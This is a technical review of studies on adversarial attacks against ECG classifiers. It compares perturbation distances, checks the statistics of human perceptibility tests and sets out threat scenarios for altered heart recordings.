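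Perturbations transfer only because networks share weaknesses. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that the members of an ensemble, a group of networks that classify together, often share vulnerabilities. On medical images, transformers seem to share them most. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that 91.1% to 93.4% of attacks transferred from one vision transformer to another, compared with 72% to 82.4% between CNNs. These transfers are within one family of networks, so they don't conflict with the low rates between Jia and Liao's CNN and their hybrid.

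### Transformers and pretrained encoders

Most published attacks on ECG classifiers target convolutional networks, and newer designs have been studied less. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) attacked recurrent, convolutional and transformer classifiers on three UCR datasets, none of which contains ECGs. They trained a second network to produce the perturbation in a single pass. Their method then keeps only the sign of each output and multiplies it by the L-infinity limit, which gives the same square-wave form as the fast gradient sign method. They report results comparable to strong gradient attacks in less time per example.

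Training the second network requires gradients from the target, although Baronov and colleagues describe the setting as black-box. A variant learns from stored gradient attacks instead, but someone with access to the gradients must first compute them. The method saves time only after training, so it suits an attacker who wants to alter many recordings.

Kroll tested encoders, networks trained on unlabelled data to turn a series into a list of features for a separate classifier. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on 128 UCR datasets, the TS2Vec encoder lost at most 8% of its accuracy. Series2Vec was vulnerable, especially to universal perturbations, and TS-TCC fell in between. Kroll attributes TS2Vec's robustness to its training, which compares features at individual time steps and at several time scales.

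For comparison, the one-step attack by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, with the same limit, reduced a ResNet's accuracy by 43.2% on average across 85 UCR datasets. TS2Vec may be much more robust, or the attacks on it may have been poor at finding adversarial examples. Raising the limit step by step, which Kroll did not do, would help distinguish these explanations, because a working attack should eventually bring accuracy close to zero.

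Foundation models for ECGs are far larger than any of these networks. They are trained on large collections of recordings, and users then adapt them to particular diagnoses. *Benchmarking ECG Foundational Models* (2025) compares eight of them. ECGFounder is a CNN with 33.8 million parameters, trained on 10.7 million samples, and ST-MEM is a transformer with 90.3 million parameters, trained on 174,000. Wessell's MLP for ECG200 has about 0.55 million parameters and was trained on 100 beats.

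Benchmarks of these models have mostly measured diagnostic performance, according to *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which adds tests of how the models represent ECGs internally. Results from adversarial attacks on these models are hard to find, and the success rates on small single-beat networks don't show how well such attacks would work. Transfer deserves particular attention because, if several hospitals adapt the same public model, an attacker could compute a perturbation on the public version and try it against all of them.

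## Perturbation size when success rates are held equal

An attack's average perturbation size depends on which beats it succeeds on. Suppose four beats need changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 before a network mislabels them. An attack that succeeds on only the first three has an average of 0.2, while a better attack that succeeds on all four with the same changes has an average of 0.4.

Carlini and Wagner's results on handwritten digits show how unequal success rates can distort comparisons of perturbation size. They compared seven forms of the misclassification term f. When they aimed for the hardest target label, a form based on the network's output probabilities succeeded on 18% of images, with an average L2 distance of 2.93. A form based on logits, close to the one they adopted, succeeded on every image, with an average of 6.03. Both averages cover only successes, so the weaker attack appears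 to need about half the change. The heartbeat results of Gu and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. Success against the TCN classifier ranged from 76.23% for the fast gradient sign method to 84.63% for PGD, so the distances listed beside those rates don't all cover the same beats.

Wessell therefore compared distances using runs that fooled the network on 89% to 95% of beats. The upper limit matters because, once an attack succeeds on every beat, raising c makes the perturbations larger without improving success. The success rates still match only approximately. If the sizes of the changes needed to fool the network are spread evenly from zero upwards, the average change is 7% larger over the easiest 95% of beats than over the easiest 89%, and the average squared change is 14% larger. Differences of about this size between the distances therefore mean little.

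Matching attacks at one success rate also compares them at only one point on a curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly against perturbation size, and shows that the curves of different networks can cross. On small colour photographs, moving away from the benchmark's usual L2 limit shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. Curves for two attacks can cross in the same way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that an attack that minimises distance gives the whole curve with almost no extra work, because the researcher only has to sort the successful examples by perturbation size. Wessell measured every example, so the thesis's data could supply such curves.

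### Why equal c is not a fair basis

The value of c an attack needs depends on the units of its distance, which may be why the Wasserstein attack succeeded at values so low that Wessell could not explain them. In the thesis, the L2 attack on the ECG200 CNN produced an average squared change of 0.012 per sample, which is an L2 distance of about 1.07 over 96 samples. The same perturbations had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.039, which suggests that the L2 penalty is about 27 times as large.

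Kingma and Ba (2014) show in *Adam* that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the optimiser's steps unchanged. Minimising L2/27 with c = 0.1 therefore follows the same path as minimising L2 with c = 2.7, even if the run stops before it reaches a minimum.

This explanation holds only if the code penalised the L2 distance as written in the thesis. If it penalised the mean squared change instead, the L2 penalty in this example would be 0.012, smaller than the Wasserstein penalty, and the units would shift c in the opposite direction.

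Carlini and Wagner searched for a separate c for each image, in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimiser steps. They also found that a large c makes the first steps greedy, which leads to larger perturbations than necessary. Wessell applied one c to all 100 beats, so a value high enough for the beats that were hard to attack was probably too high for the easy ones.

### Each attack on the other attacks' measures

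The table gives Wessell's averages for two of the networks trained on ECG200.

| Network | Attack | "L2" | "L1" | Wasserstein | DTW | Fréchet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | L2 | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0.039 | 4.4 | 0.214 |
| CNN | L-infinity | 0.029 | 0.147 | 0.079 | 10.3 | 0.203 |
| CNN | Wasserstein | 0.079 | 0.197 | 0.006 | 12.4 | 0.566 |
| MLP | L2 | 0.005 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 4.0 | 0.209 |
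| MLP | L-infinity | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.051 | 9.1 | 0.168 |
| MLP | Wasserstein | 0.028 | 0.120 | 0.005 | 9.3 | 0.422 |

The first two columns need different labels. DTW matches samples to minimize their total difference, so when it uses absolute differences, the result can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes. The DTW distance is 4.4, so the 0.064 in the "L1" column can't be that sum. The column must hold the average absolute change per sample, which makes the sum 6.1.

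The "L2" column probably holds the mean squared change. It cannot hold the ordinary L2 distance, because the reported Fréchet distance is larger. It could hold the L2 distance divided by the number of samples, but the L-infinity attack on the ECG5000 FCN would then have a root-mean-square change of 2.25, nearly six times its average absolute change of 0.391. An attack that limits the largest change should not produce such a spiky perturbation. If the column holds the mean squared change, the root-mean-square change is 0.44, which is far more plausible.

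Each attack does best on its own measure or a closely related one. On the CNN, the Wasserstein attack's Wasserstein distance is less than a sixth of the L2 attack's, but its squared change is more than six times as large and its DTW distance nearly three times as large. The L-infinity attack has the smallest Fréchet distance, which, like L-infinity, measures a largest gap. Its advantage on the CNN, 0.203 against 0.214, is too small to be reliable because the success rates are not matched exactly, but its advantage on the MLP is clearer.

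The L2 attack has the lowest figures in three columns, but these columns are not independent. For the CNN, the DTW distance is between 66% and 73% of the summed absolute change for every attack, so it largely repeats the "L1" column. Outside medicine, *TabAttackBench* (2025) reports that L2 attacks on tabular data also stay consistently closer to the original than L-infinity attacks, and attributes this to what each attack minimises.

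The ratio of the root-mean-square change to the average absolute change, taken from the first two columns, indicates how each attack distributes its changes over the beat. The ratio is 1 if every sample changes by the same amount and 1.15 if the changes are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. For the L-infinity attack it is 1.16 on the CNN and 1.13 on the MLP, while for the L2 attack it is 1.7 and 1.6, although differences between beats also raise these ratios somewhat. The L-infinity attack therefore seems to alter the whole beat by modest amounts, as it would if its threshold penalty left the starting noise unchanged. The L2 attack concentrates its changes in fewer places.

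The Wasserstein attack probably achieves a small distance on its own measure by rearranging voltages. Wessell's figures are consistent with the voltage-based version of the distance, which compares sorted voltages and ignores their timing. If two samples at 0.3 and 0.5 exchange values, each changes by 0.2 but the sorted list stays the same, so an attack that minimises this distance can make many such exchanges while barely increasing it. On the CNN, the Wasserstein attack changed the average sample by 0.197 but the sorted voltages by only 0.006, about 3% as much. For the L2 attack, the proportion is 61%.

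### When an attack loses on its own measure

In eleven of the thesis's twelve combinations of dataset and network, the Wasserstein attack has a larger squared change than the L-infinity attack. In the twelfth, the ECG200 FCN, the two differ by only 0.001. The Wasserstein attack's disadvantage against the L2 attack varies more. Both have a squared change of 0.079 on the ECG200 FCN, but the Wasserstein attack's is nearly nine times as large as the L2 attack's on the ECGFiveDays MLP.

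The L2 attack should have the smallest squared change every time, but in three cases the L-infinity attack's was smaller:

| Dataset and network | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECG200 ResNet | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| ECG5000 FCN | 0.221 | 0.190 |
| ECG5000 MLP (about 70% success) | 0.114 | 0.085 |

The L2 attack's perturbations are 16% to 34% larger in L2 distance than the other attack's. This could not happen with a perfect search and the same beats fooled, because the L2 attack could have used the other attack's perturbations. Unless the small differences in success rate account for the gaps, the L2 attack must have missed smaller perturbations on at least some beats. The gaps give a rough idea of how far the search can distort a comparison between distances.

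Scionis and colleagues address this by running several attacks and keeping, for each input, the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. They call the result the attack frontier. An L2 frontier for Wessell's beats would include perturbations from the L-infinity, Wasserstein and mixed attacks whenever those were smaller in L2. This would give a tighter upper estimate of the change an attacker needs.

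### Mixing L2 and Wasserstein

Wessell hoped that the mixed attack, which weights the Wasserstein distance by α and the L2 distance by 1 − α, would keep the strengths of both. On the ECG200 networks, the smallest mean squared change fell from 0.079 with the L2 attack to 0.042 with a mixed one for the FCN, and from 0.023 to 0.006 for the ResNet. The L2 attack remained the best on the CNN and the MLP. Wessell treats these figures as preliminary evidence that mixed attacks are better in most cases.

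The next table shows how the mean squared change varied with α. Its last column gives the number of combinations, out of twelve, in which the mixed attack had a smaller squared change than the L2 attack.

| Attack | ECG200 FCN | ECG200 ResNet | ECG5000 FCN | Smaller than L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.221 | – |
| α = 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.217 | 6 of 12 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.289 | 6 of 12 |
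| α = 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.020 | 0.436 | 3 of 12 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.550 | 4 of 12 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.371 | 3 of 12 |

No value of α beat the L2 attack more than half the time. An α of 0.75 did best on both ECG200 networks but worst on the ECG5000 FCN. Comparing the best of five mixed attacks with a single L2 attack also favours the mixture. If all six settings were equally good, L2 would be best in about two of the twelve combinations by chance. It was the outright best in three and tied for best in a fourth.

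The perturbation size varies too irregularly with α to reflect a gradual trade-off between two distances. On the ECG200 FCN, the squared change doubles between α = 0.25 and 0.5, halves at 0.75 and doubles again at 0.9. A coarse set of values for c is a more likely explanation than lucky random starts, since the run that falls in the 89% to 95% window may use a c well above the smallest that would have sufficed. Wessell suggests that a lucky start could explain similar jumps in plots of a single beat, but such luck should mostly cancel in an average over about 90 beats.

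The attacks also differ in the margin κ, which sets how confidently the network must be wrong. Wessell fixed it at 0 for every mixed attack but generally tried 0, 1 and 2 for the others. A larger margin usually requires a larger perturbation, so some of the mixed attacks' advantage may come from their smaller margin. The thesis doesn't list the margin used for each row. Wessell also ran the mixed attack at α = 0, which is the L2 attack with a margin of 0, and publishing the perturbation sizes from that run would settle the question.

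At α = 0.1 the Wasserstein term may have had almost no effect. The voltage-based distance never exceeds the average absolute change, which for 96 samples is at most about a tenth of the L2 distance. The whole penalty therefore lies between 0.90 and 0.91 times the L2 distance, which makes the attack nearly identical to the L2 attack with c raised by about a tenth. Yet on the ResNet its squared change was about a third of the L2 attack's. If the code penalises the L2 distance, as assumed here, this improvement must have come from the margin, the choice of c or the search. If it penalises the mean squared change instead, the Wasserstein term would supply a little over a quarter of the penalty at the reported sizes and could have had a real effect.

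### Whether the printed settings can produce these sizes

The thesis's pseudocode starts from noise with a standard deviation of 1 and takes 50 Adam steps of about 0.01, so a sample can move by about 0.5 in total. Even if the optimiser ignored the network and only removed noise, the mean squared change would still be about 0.42. With Adam's usual settings, a step can be about three times larger, but only at a sample whose gradient was zero at every earlier step.

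About 38% of the samples start within 0.5 of their original values and could return to them, but the rest would keep the part of their difference that exceeds 0.5. The remaining squared change would be 35 times the 0.012 reported for the L2 attack on the ECG200 CNN. Reaching 0.012 would take about 200 steps, even if none were spent on changing the label.

Weaker starting noise would explain the small perturbations but make the large ones harder to explain. On the ECG5000 FCN, the mixed attack with α = 0.75 had an average absolute change of 0.660, but 50 steps can add at most 0.5. The noise would have to supply the rest, which would require a standard deviation of at least 0.2 even if every sample moved the full 0.5 in the direction of its noise.

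More movement, from extra steps or a higher learning rate, explains both ends of the range. Extra steps seem more likely, because Wessell tried other learning rates early on and found they had little effect. With only 50 steps and the printed noise, doubling the learning rate would have cut the leftover squared change from 0.42 to 0.15, which would have been hard to overlook.

None of this makes the measured sizes wrong, but the printed settings are not enough to reproduce them. A new implementation would need either the original code or its own calibration. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. For a comparison of sizes, the average distance should also have stopped falling. Each distance measure needs its own check, because 50 steps may be enough for one penalty and too few for another.

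### Wasserstein and L-infinity PGD at the same scale

Wang and colleagues compared their bounded Wasserstein attack with L-infinity PGD at equal success rates. They plotted three randomly chosen examples and judged the Wasserstein perturbations to be smaller and less distinguishable. This seems to contradict Wessell, whose Wasserstein attack usually made larger changes than the L-infinity attack.

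The algorithms differ enough to explain the disagreement. Ordinary PGD takes sign steps and does not shrink a perturbation that is already within the limit, so it tends to change most samples in a signal by the full amount allowed. Wessell's L-infinity attack instead keeps lowering its threshold. Wasserstein PGD clips the perturbation before bringing it within the Wasserstein limit, a step that Wessell's Wasserstein attack lacks. Differences between the two papers' results therefore also reflect how strongly each algorithm limits the size of its perturbations.

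To compare the attacks at equal scale, Wang and colleagues limited L-infinity PGD to the largest L-infinity norm among the Wasserstein examples. All of those examples fall within that limit, so a perfect L-infinity attack would succeed at least as often. The higher success rate of Wasserstein PGD therefore reflects how well the attacks search rather than which distance they use. Most of the Wasserstein examples are probably well below the limit, since it was based on the largest norm.

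An experiment could show this by starting L-infinity PGD from the finished Wasserstein examples and keeping the best result found. Its success rate could not be lower than the Wasserstein attack's. Conversely, if the Wasserstein limit were set to the largest Wasserstein distance among successful L-infinity examples, a perfect Wasserstein attack would succeed at least as often as the L-infinity attack. In theory, the advantage always goes to the distance whose limit is set wide enough to contain the other attack's examples.

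PGD can succeed with a small perturbation limit and fail with a larger one. For example, a network might mislabel a beat only when one sample rises by between 0.05 and 0.12. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, an attack with a limit of 0.1 ends at 0.1 and succeeds. With a limit of 0.2, it ends at 0.2, where the label is correct again, and an attack that checks only its last position counts this as a failure. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever falls as the limit grows. Wasserstein PGD showed such falls on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays.

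## Whether people notice the changes

Researchers often call an adversarial perturbation imperceptible, which can mean any of three things: a person cannot tell the altered trace from the original when shown both, the altered trace does not look artificial on its own, or a clinician who read it would give the same diagnosis. A heartbeat with a slightly taller T wave may be easy to tell from its original and still look natural. A rough baseline may look artificial without changing the diagnosis.

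Numerical distances are only proxies for these judgements, and few ECG studies have asked people directly. Han et al. and Chen et al. tested both whether people could see the changes and whether the changes affected their diagnosis. Wessell tested whether single beats looked artificial.

### Side by side with the original

Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the 2017 PhysioNet challenge. They report in a preprint that the smooth attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attack counted as successful only if the network labeled them "normal", because a missed case can lead to a stroke. For the others, any wrong label counted.

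A medicine specialist and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology (the heart's electrical activity) viewed pairs of traces, one original and one altered. The two clinicians picked out the altered trace 95% of the time on average in 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD, and 62% of the time in 100 pairs made with the smooth attack, which averages the perturbation over neighbouring samples.

Guessing would give a score of about 50%. If a viewer either sees the alteration or guesses, a score of 62% means they saw it in 24% of pairs, and 95% means they saw it in 90%. The clinicians judged the PGD pairs first, so any practice effect would have helped them with the smooth ones.

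The preprint's claim that the smooth examples are indistinguishable from the originals is too strong. The electrophysiologist was right 65% of the time and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get 65 or more right less than once in 500 attempts. Yet in a 2020 Healio interview, *Safety reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings*, a member of the research team said that no human reviewer, not even an expert electrophysiologist, would see a difference.

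The task may also underestimate how visible the changes were, because a viewer can clearly see that two traces differ and still not know which is the original. Asking viewers whether two traces are the same or different, with some identical pairs mixed in, would measure only whether they can see a difference.

Both attacks had the same limit on the largest change, so an L-infinity limit is evidently a poor guide to what a clinician will see. But smoothing also tends to shrink a perturbation, and Han and colleagues did not match the two attacks on L2 distance or success rate, so some of the improvement may come from smaller changes rather than smoother ones.

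Chen and colleagues compared three distances (L2, smoothness and a combination of the two) at nearly equal success rates. They made 3,900 targeted attacks with each. The percentages in the paper correspond to 31 failures with L2, one with smoothness and none with the combination. The target was "normal" in 29 of the 31 L2 failures.

The viewing test used 57 people without medical expertise, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each trial showed an original ECG and two altered versions made with different distances, and the viewer chose the version closer to the original. Each of the three comparisons had 600 sets, and five people judged each set, for a total of 9,000 answers. The table shows how often each distance won the majority.

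| Comparison | Won 4 or 5 votes of 5 | Won 3 votes of 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness over L2 | 58.67% | 22.67% | 81.34% |
| Combination over L2 | 65.5% | 18.5% | 84% |
| Smoothness over combination | 31.83% | 27.83% | 59.67% |

Counting majorities makes a preference look stronger than it is in the individual answers. The first row and the matching figures for L2 imply that between 64% and 78% of individual answers favoured smoothness, which is still a clear preference. A few people's habits can't explain it, because nobody could give more than 2% of the answers in any comparison. However, the paper's p-values are somewhat too small, because they were calculated as if all the answers were independent.

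The attacks all used the same settings. If these included the success weight c, the L2 attack was penalized far more than the smoothness attack for the same change. For example, a zigzag of ±0.1 over 9,000 samples has a squared L2 distance of 90 but a smoothness distance of only 0.04. The L2 perturbations should then have been smaller, but viewers still thought the smooth versions were closer to the original.

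Adding an L2 term to the smoothness distance restrains tall changes, but it didn't help with these viewers, who preferred plain smoothness in about 60% of sets. (The combination's slightly better score against L2, 84% compared with 81.34%, is within the range of chance.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that most people find the smooth perturbations harder to notice. But their test was a ranking, so the version judged closer to the original may still look different from it. Only Han and colleagues estimated how often viewers can pick out a smooth perturbation. Their pairs test used a different smoothing method and had only two viewers.

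### A single beat with nothing to compare it to

Wessell asked six medical professionals at Emory University Hospital, all with experience of reading ECGs, to label single beats as natural or computer generated. The altered beats came from attacks on the MLP, FCN and ResNet for ECG200 and ECG5000, mostly at success rates of 90% to 95%. Every beat appeared as a plain black line. There were 206 altered beats and 13 real ones. (The thesis also gives the total as 218, but the number of answers fits 219.)

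| Beats | Called natural | Answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 | 72 | 180 | 40.0% |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 | 76 | 180 | 42.2% |
| L-infinity | 75 | 174 | 43.1% |
| Mixed, α = 0.75 | 78 | 180 | 43.3% |
| Mixed, α = 0.25 | 77 | 174 | 44.3% |
| Mixed, α = 0.9 | 81 | 180 | 45.0% |
| Wasserstein | 77 | 168 | 45.8% |
| Real beats | 40 | 78 | 51.3% |

The Wasserstein beats passed as natural most often and the L2 beats least often. To see whether chance could explain the gap, pool the two groups. Readers called 149 of 348 beats natural, or 42.8%. If both kinds of beat really had that rate, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of

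√(0.428 × 0.572 × (1/180 + 1/168)) = 0.053

The observed difference is 0.058 with a standard error of 0.053, so z is about 1.1, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If there were no real difference between the distances, a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a 5-point advantage for L2 to a 16-point advantage for Wasserstein.

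Wessell also found no significant differences in t-tests on the share of readers who called each beat natural. Wessell describes 0.2 as the confidence level that the L2 and Wasserstein results differ. Recomputing the test from the reported standard deviations gives a p-value of 0.19, so the 0.2 is probably a p-value, which would correspond to a confidence level of 0.8. The 0.29 for L2 against the mixed attack with α = 0.9 also matches a p-value.

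The thesis cites a rising trend as α increases from L2 towards Wasserstein. The shares rise overall, though the share at α = 0.75 is lower than at α = 0.25. A standard trend test across the six groups gives a z of about 1.05, so this pattern is no stronger evidence than the direct comparison.

A true difference of six points, say 40% against 46%, would need a much larger study. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold, the number of answers per group is about

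(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

With six readers, that means about 177 altered beats for each distance, compared with 28 to 30 in the thesis. A study of the thesis's size would detect such a difference only about one time in five, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that beats altered under the different distances look alike.

A more basic problem is that the readers could barely tell altered beats from real ones. They called 43.4% of the altered beats natural, against 51.3% of the real beats, and that difference isn't significant either (z is about 1.4). They were right 56% of the time, while answering "computer generated" every time would have scored 94%, because 94% of the beats were altered.

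The readers also did not agree about which beats looked wrong. If six people answer independently and each has a 40% chance of saying "natural", the share of "natural" answers per beat has a standard deviation of 0.20. The observed standard deviation was 0.189 for the L2 beats, and for six of the seven attacks it was below the value expected from random answers, so most of the answers may have been guesses.

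After the study, one reader told Wessell that physicians have very little experience with single-heartbeat ECGs. A physician normally reads a strip with many beats, often from twelve leads, on a grid that shows voltage and time. An odd bump or interval stands out against the neighbouring beats. A single z-normalised beat has no neighbours or voltage scale, and the ECG5000 beats have also lost their original durations, so a reader could hardly know what a natural beat should look like in this form.

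### Synthetic ECGs as a comparison

Longer recordings don't necessarily make the judgement easy. Researchers who train networks to generate whole ECGs often ask cardiologists to tell them from real ones. In *PPGFlowECG* (2025), five cardiologists sorted 50 real and 50 synthetic recordings. Most scored close to 50%, and the best scored 65%. Three cardiologists in *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* scored 52%, 44% and 44% on 50 samples. With only 50 samples, each of these three scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a cardiologist with some ability to tell the difference could easily have scored near chance.

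A network generated these ECGs entirely, so they are not adversarial examples, which are made by adding small changes to a recording. But if experts often fail to recognise an entirely generated trace, an altered trace that they judge natural may have passed an easy test. This kind of test can expose a crude attack but is less suited to ranking several subtle ones.

The results can also depend on how the ECG is presented. *GenECG* describes synthetic images of ECG printouts, made by plotting real recordings from PTB-XL and then degrading the images to look like photographs. Healthcare professionals told these from real-world images with 63.9% accuracy in a first round and 59.8% in a second. After the researchers used the professionals' comments to make the images more realistic, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The heartbeats were real throughout, so the readers must have responded to the presentation.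 An attack study therefore has to draw real and altered traces in exactly the same way, as Wessell did.

Readers also differ in how willing they are to call a trace artificial. In *DiffuSETS*, a study of generated twelve-lead ECGs, the cardiologists applied different criteria, so they differed in how many traces they judged to be real. When readers see many altered traces and few real ones, the share they call natural depends on both this willingness and their ability to see the alterations.

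Whether people are warned also affects what they notice. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, a Reuters report, describes a test in which 17 radiologists reviewed 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI. Before they knew the purpose of the study, 41% of the radiologists spotted the generated images. Once they knew, their average accuracy was 75%. The clinicians in the pairs test by Han and colleagues and the readers in Wessell's study knew they were looking for artificial traces. In ordinary practice, where nobody expects tampering, people would probably notice less.

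### Whether the diagnosis changes

An adversarial example should leave the correct diagnosis unchanged, and both Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that it nearly always did. In the study by Han and colleagues, two clinicians judged whether the original and smoothly altered ECGs in each of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), a report on the version published in *Nature Medicine*, describes the remaining 1.4% as the share of readings that the clinicians mislabelled, rather than the share of pairs they did not place in the same class.

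The clinicians compared traces in pairs, although that description suggests they diagnosed each one separately. Clinicians are likely to answer "same class" when two traces look nearly identical, whatever the diagnosis is. The result shows that the alterations rarely looked medically important next to the original, but it is weaker evidence of what a clinician would say about the altered trace alone.

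Chen and colleagues set a stricter task, in which three cardiologists classified 48 traces in shuffled order. The traces were 12 recordings (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with another rhythm disorder) and three altered versions of each, made with L2, smoothness and the combination of the two. All three cardiologists gave every altered trace, including the L2 versions, the same label as its original. Their labels for the originals differed from the dataset's only once, when one cardiologist labelled a recording of atrial fibrillation as another rhythm disorder.

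The test cannot rank the distances because the diagnosis did not change in any of the 108 judgements. Each distance had only 12 altered recordings. Even if 20% of such recordings would change a cardiologist's diagnosis, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no changes among 12. The cardiologists also saw four versions of every recording and may have recognised some of them.

Clinicians rarely agree completely when they read single-lead ECGs. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* compares two cardiologists' readings of 1,843 unaltered recordings. One diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 235 and the other in 179, but both did in only 137. They disagreed about the diagnosis in 140 recordings, or 7.6%. Chen and colleagues probably used clearer recordings than average, since they attacked only those that the network had classified correctly.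 A larger test should have each clinician read some of the original recordings twice, so that ordinary inconsistency is not counted as an effect of the attack.

A change to an ECG can be visible without arousing suspicion or altering the diagnosis. The cardiologists in the study by Chen and colleagues apparently noticed some of the alterations but attributed them to instrument noise. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys of the trace. Han and colleagues likewise suggest that people rely on coarse features such as the spacing of the R peaks, which small perturbations barely affect.

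This explanation works best for rhythm disorders, which both studies used. A small L2 or L-infinity limit keeps the QRS complexes in place, which largely preserves the evidence clinicians use to judge rhythm. The explanation works less well for heart attacks, because diagnosing them depends more on the height of the ST segment.

Jia and Liao's universal attack raised that segment. They tried amplitude limits from 0.02 to 0.60 millivolts in five of the chest leads. They report that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 millivolts consistent with genuine disease and free of visible artefacts, and that the altered ECGs therefore pass a "Visual Turing Test". They give no figures for this assessment. If it is right, the traces look natural but may well change a clinician's diagnosis, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for rhythm.

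*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used a generative model to alter chest X-rays and mislead classifiers. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same in 95.9% of cases. The attack was not designed to keep the pixel-by-pixel distance small, so a clinician can reach the same diagnosis despite changes that an L2 or L-infinity limit would exclude.

### Which distances have passed a viewing test

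The evidence best supports the smoothness distance. In a large comparison at nearly equal success rates, lay viewers clearly preferred it to L2. Similarly, clinicians found perturbations smoothed with a Gaussian much harder to pick out than those of ordinary PGD, although this smoothing is a different method from minimising the smoothness distance. For diagnosis, however, the L2 perturbations did just as well.

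An L-infinity limit allows visible perturbations, but not every attack produces them. Clinicians easily spotted PGD's square waves but found the smooth attack far harder to spot, even though it obeyed the same kind of limit. Wessell's penalised L-infinity attack did not do significantly better or worse than the others.

No human study has shown an advantage for the Wasserstein distance. Wessell's readers favoured it slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the readers could hardly recognise real beats. Comparing the running-sum Wasserstein distance directly with the smoothness distance would be especially useful, because they favour opposite kinds of change.

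Wessell proposes showing readers the original trace beside the altered one and asking how much the original was changed, using more examples and recordings of several beats. This would remove much of the guessing, but readers would be judging how different the altered trace looks instead of whether it looks artificial, so a complete study would need both tasks.

Recent work on images suggests a way to test how the size of a perturbation affects whether people notice it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images were perturbed. Each survey contained ten images in five versions, one unaltered and four with L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255. Applied to ECGs, this design would give a curve of detection against perturbation size for each distance, and the curves could be compared at equal attack success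 rates. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human tests of adversarial images, includes attention checks, such as obviously modified images. In Wessell's study, a few crudely distorted beats would have helped to show whether the readers could not see the perturbations or did not know what a single normalised beat should look like.

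## What a realistic attack requires of the distance

Studies that show altered ECGs to people assume that somebody will also look at the trace in practice. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) hold that a physician still has to check computer readings, in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, a statement by three American heart organisations. Han and colleagues consider such review impractical for consumer devices, which may soon record millions of ECGs a week. An altered ECG may therefore be checked by a clinician, by software or not at all, and what the attacker has to keep small depends on which.

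### Motives and checks

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues trace some of the most direct motives for attacks to American health insurance. Insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with machine learning, and many have begun to ask for images or text as evidence. A dishonest clinic could start by submitting another patient's image. If the insurer then checked whose image it was, the clinic could instead alter the right patient's image imperceptibly.

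Their example is a photograph of a mole, but Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for ECGs. A person's ECG is often as distinctive as a fingerprint, so comparing a new trace with the patient's earlier ones would expose a swap. A small perturbation leaves the personal pattern largely in place. (They illustrate this with a figure and did not test it on an identification system.)

A company running a drug trial could alter the recordings made after treatment so that an algorithm measures an improvement. Finlayson and colleagues add that a cheat could pick cases where the correct diagnosis is unclear. Such cases probably need only tiny changes. The easiest few per cent of recordings matter most to an attacker who can choose which ones to alter, but Wessell's average perturbation sizes cover nearly all the beats. Someone who wants to harm one particular patient has to alter that patient's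 recordings, whether or not they are easy to attack.

The person wearing the device may also have a motive for an attack. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, mention people who hide or imitate a heart condition to mislead an employer, a court or an insurer. Han and colleagues also warn of attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators, which act on the heart's signal without anyone reviewing it first.

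Perceptibility matters more when an attack causes a false alarm than when it hides a disease, because a clinician is more likely to check the trace after an alarm. If a wearable reports a normal rhythm, probably nobody opens the trace, so an attack that hides atrial fibrillation may not have to look natural.

| Check on the trace | What the attacker has to keep small |
| --- | --- |
| A clinician reads it | Visible roughness, for which the smoothness distance has the best evidence |
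| A program compares it with the patient's earlier traces | Whatever distance the program computes, such as L2 or DTW |
| A program locates the heartbeats before classifying them | The height of the change, which L-infinity limits |
| A program verifies a digital fingerprint of the file | No change is small enough |
| None | Nothing, provided the change survives the equipment |

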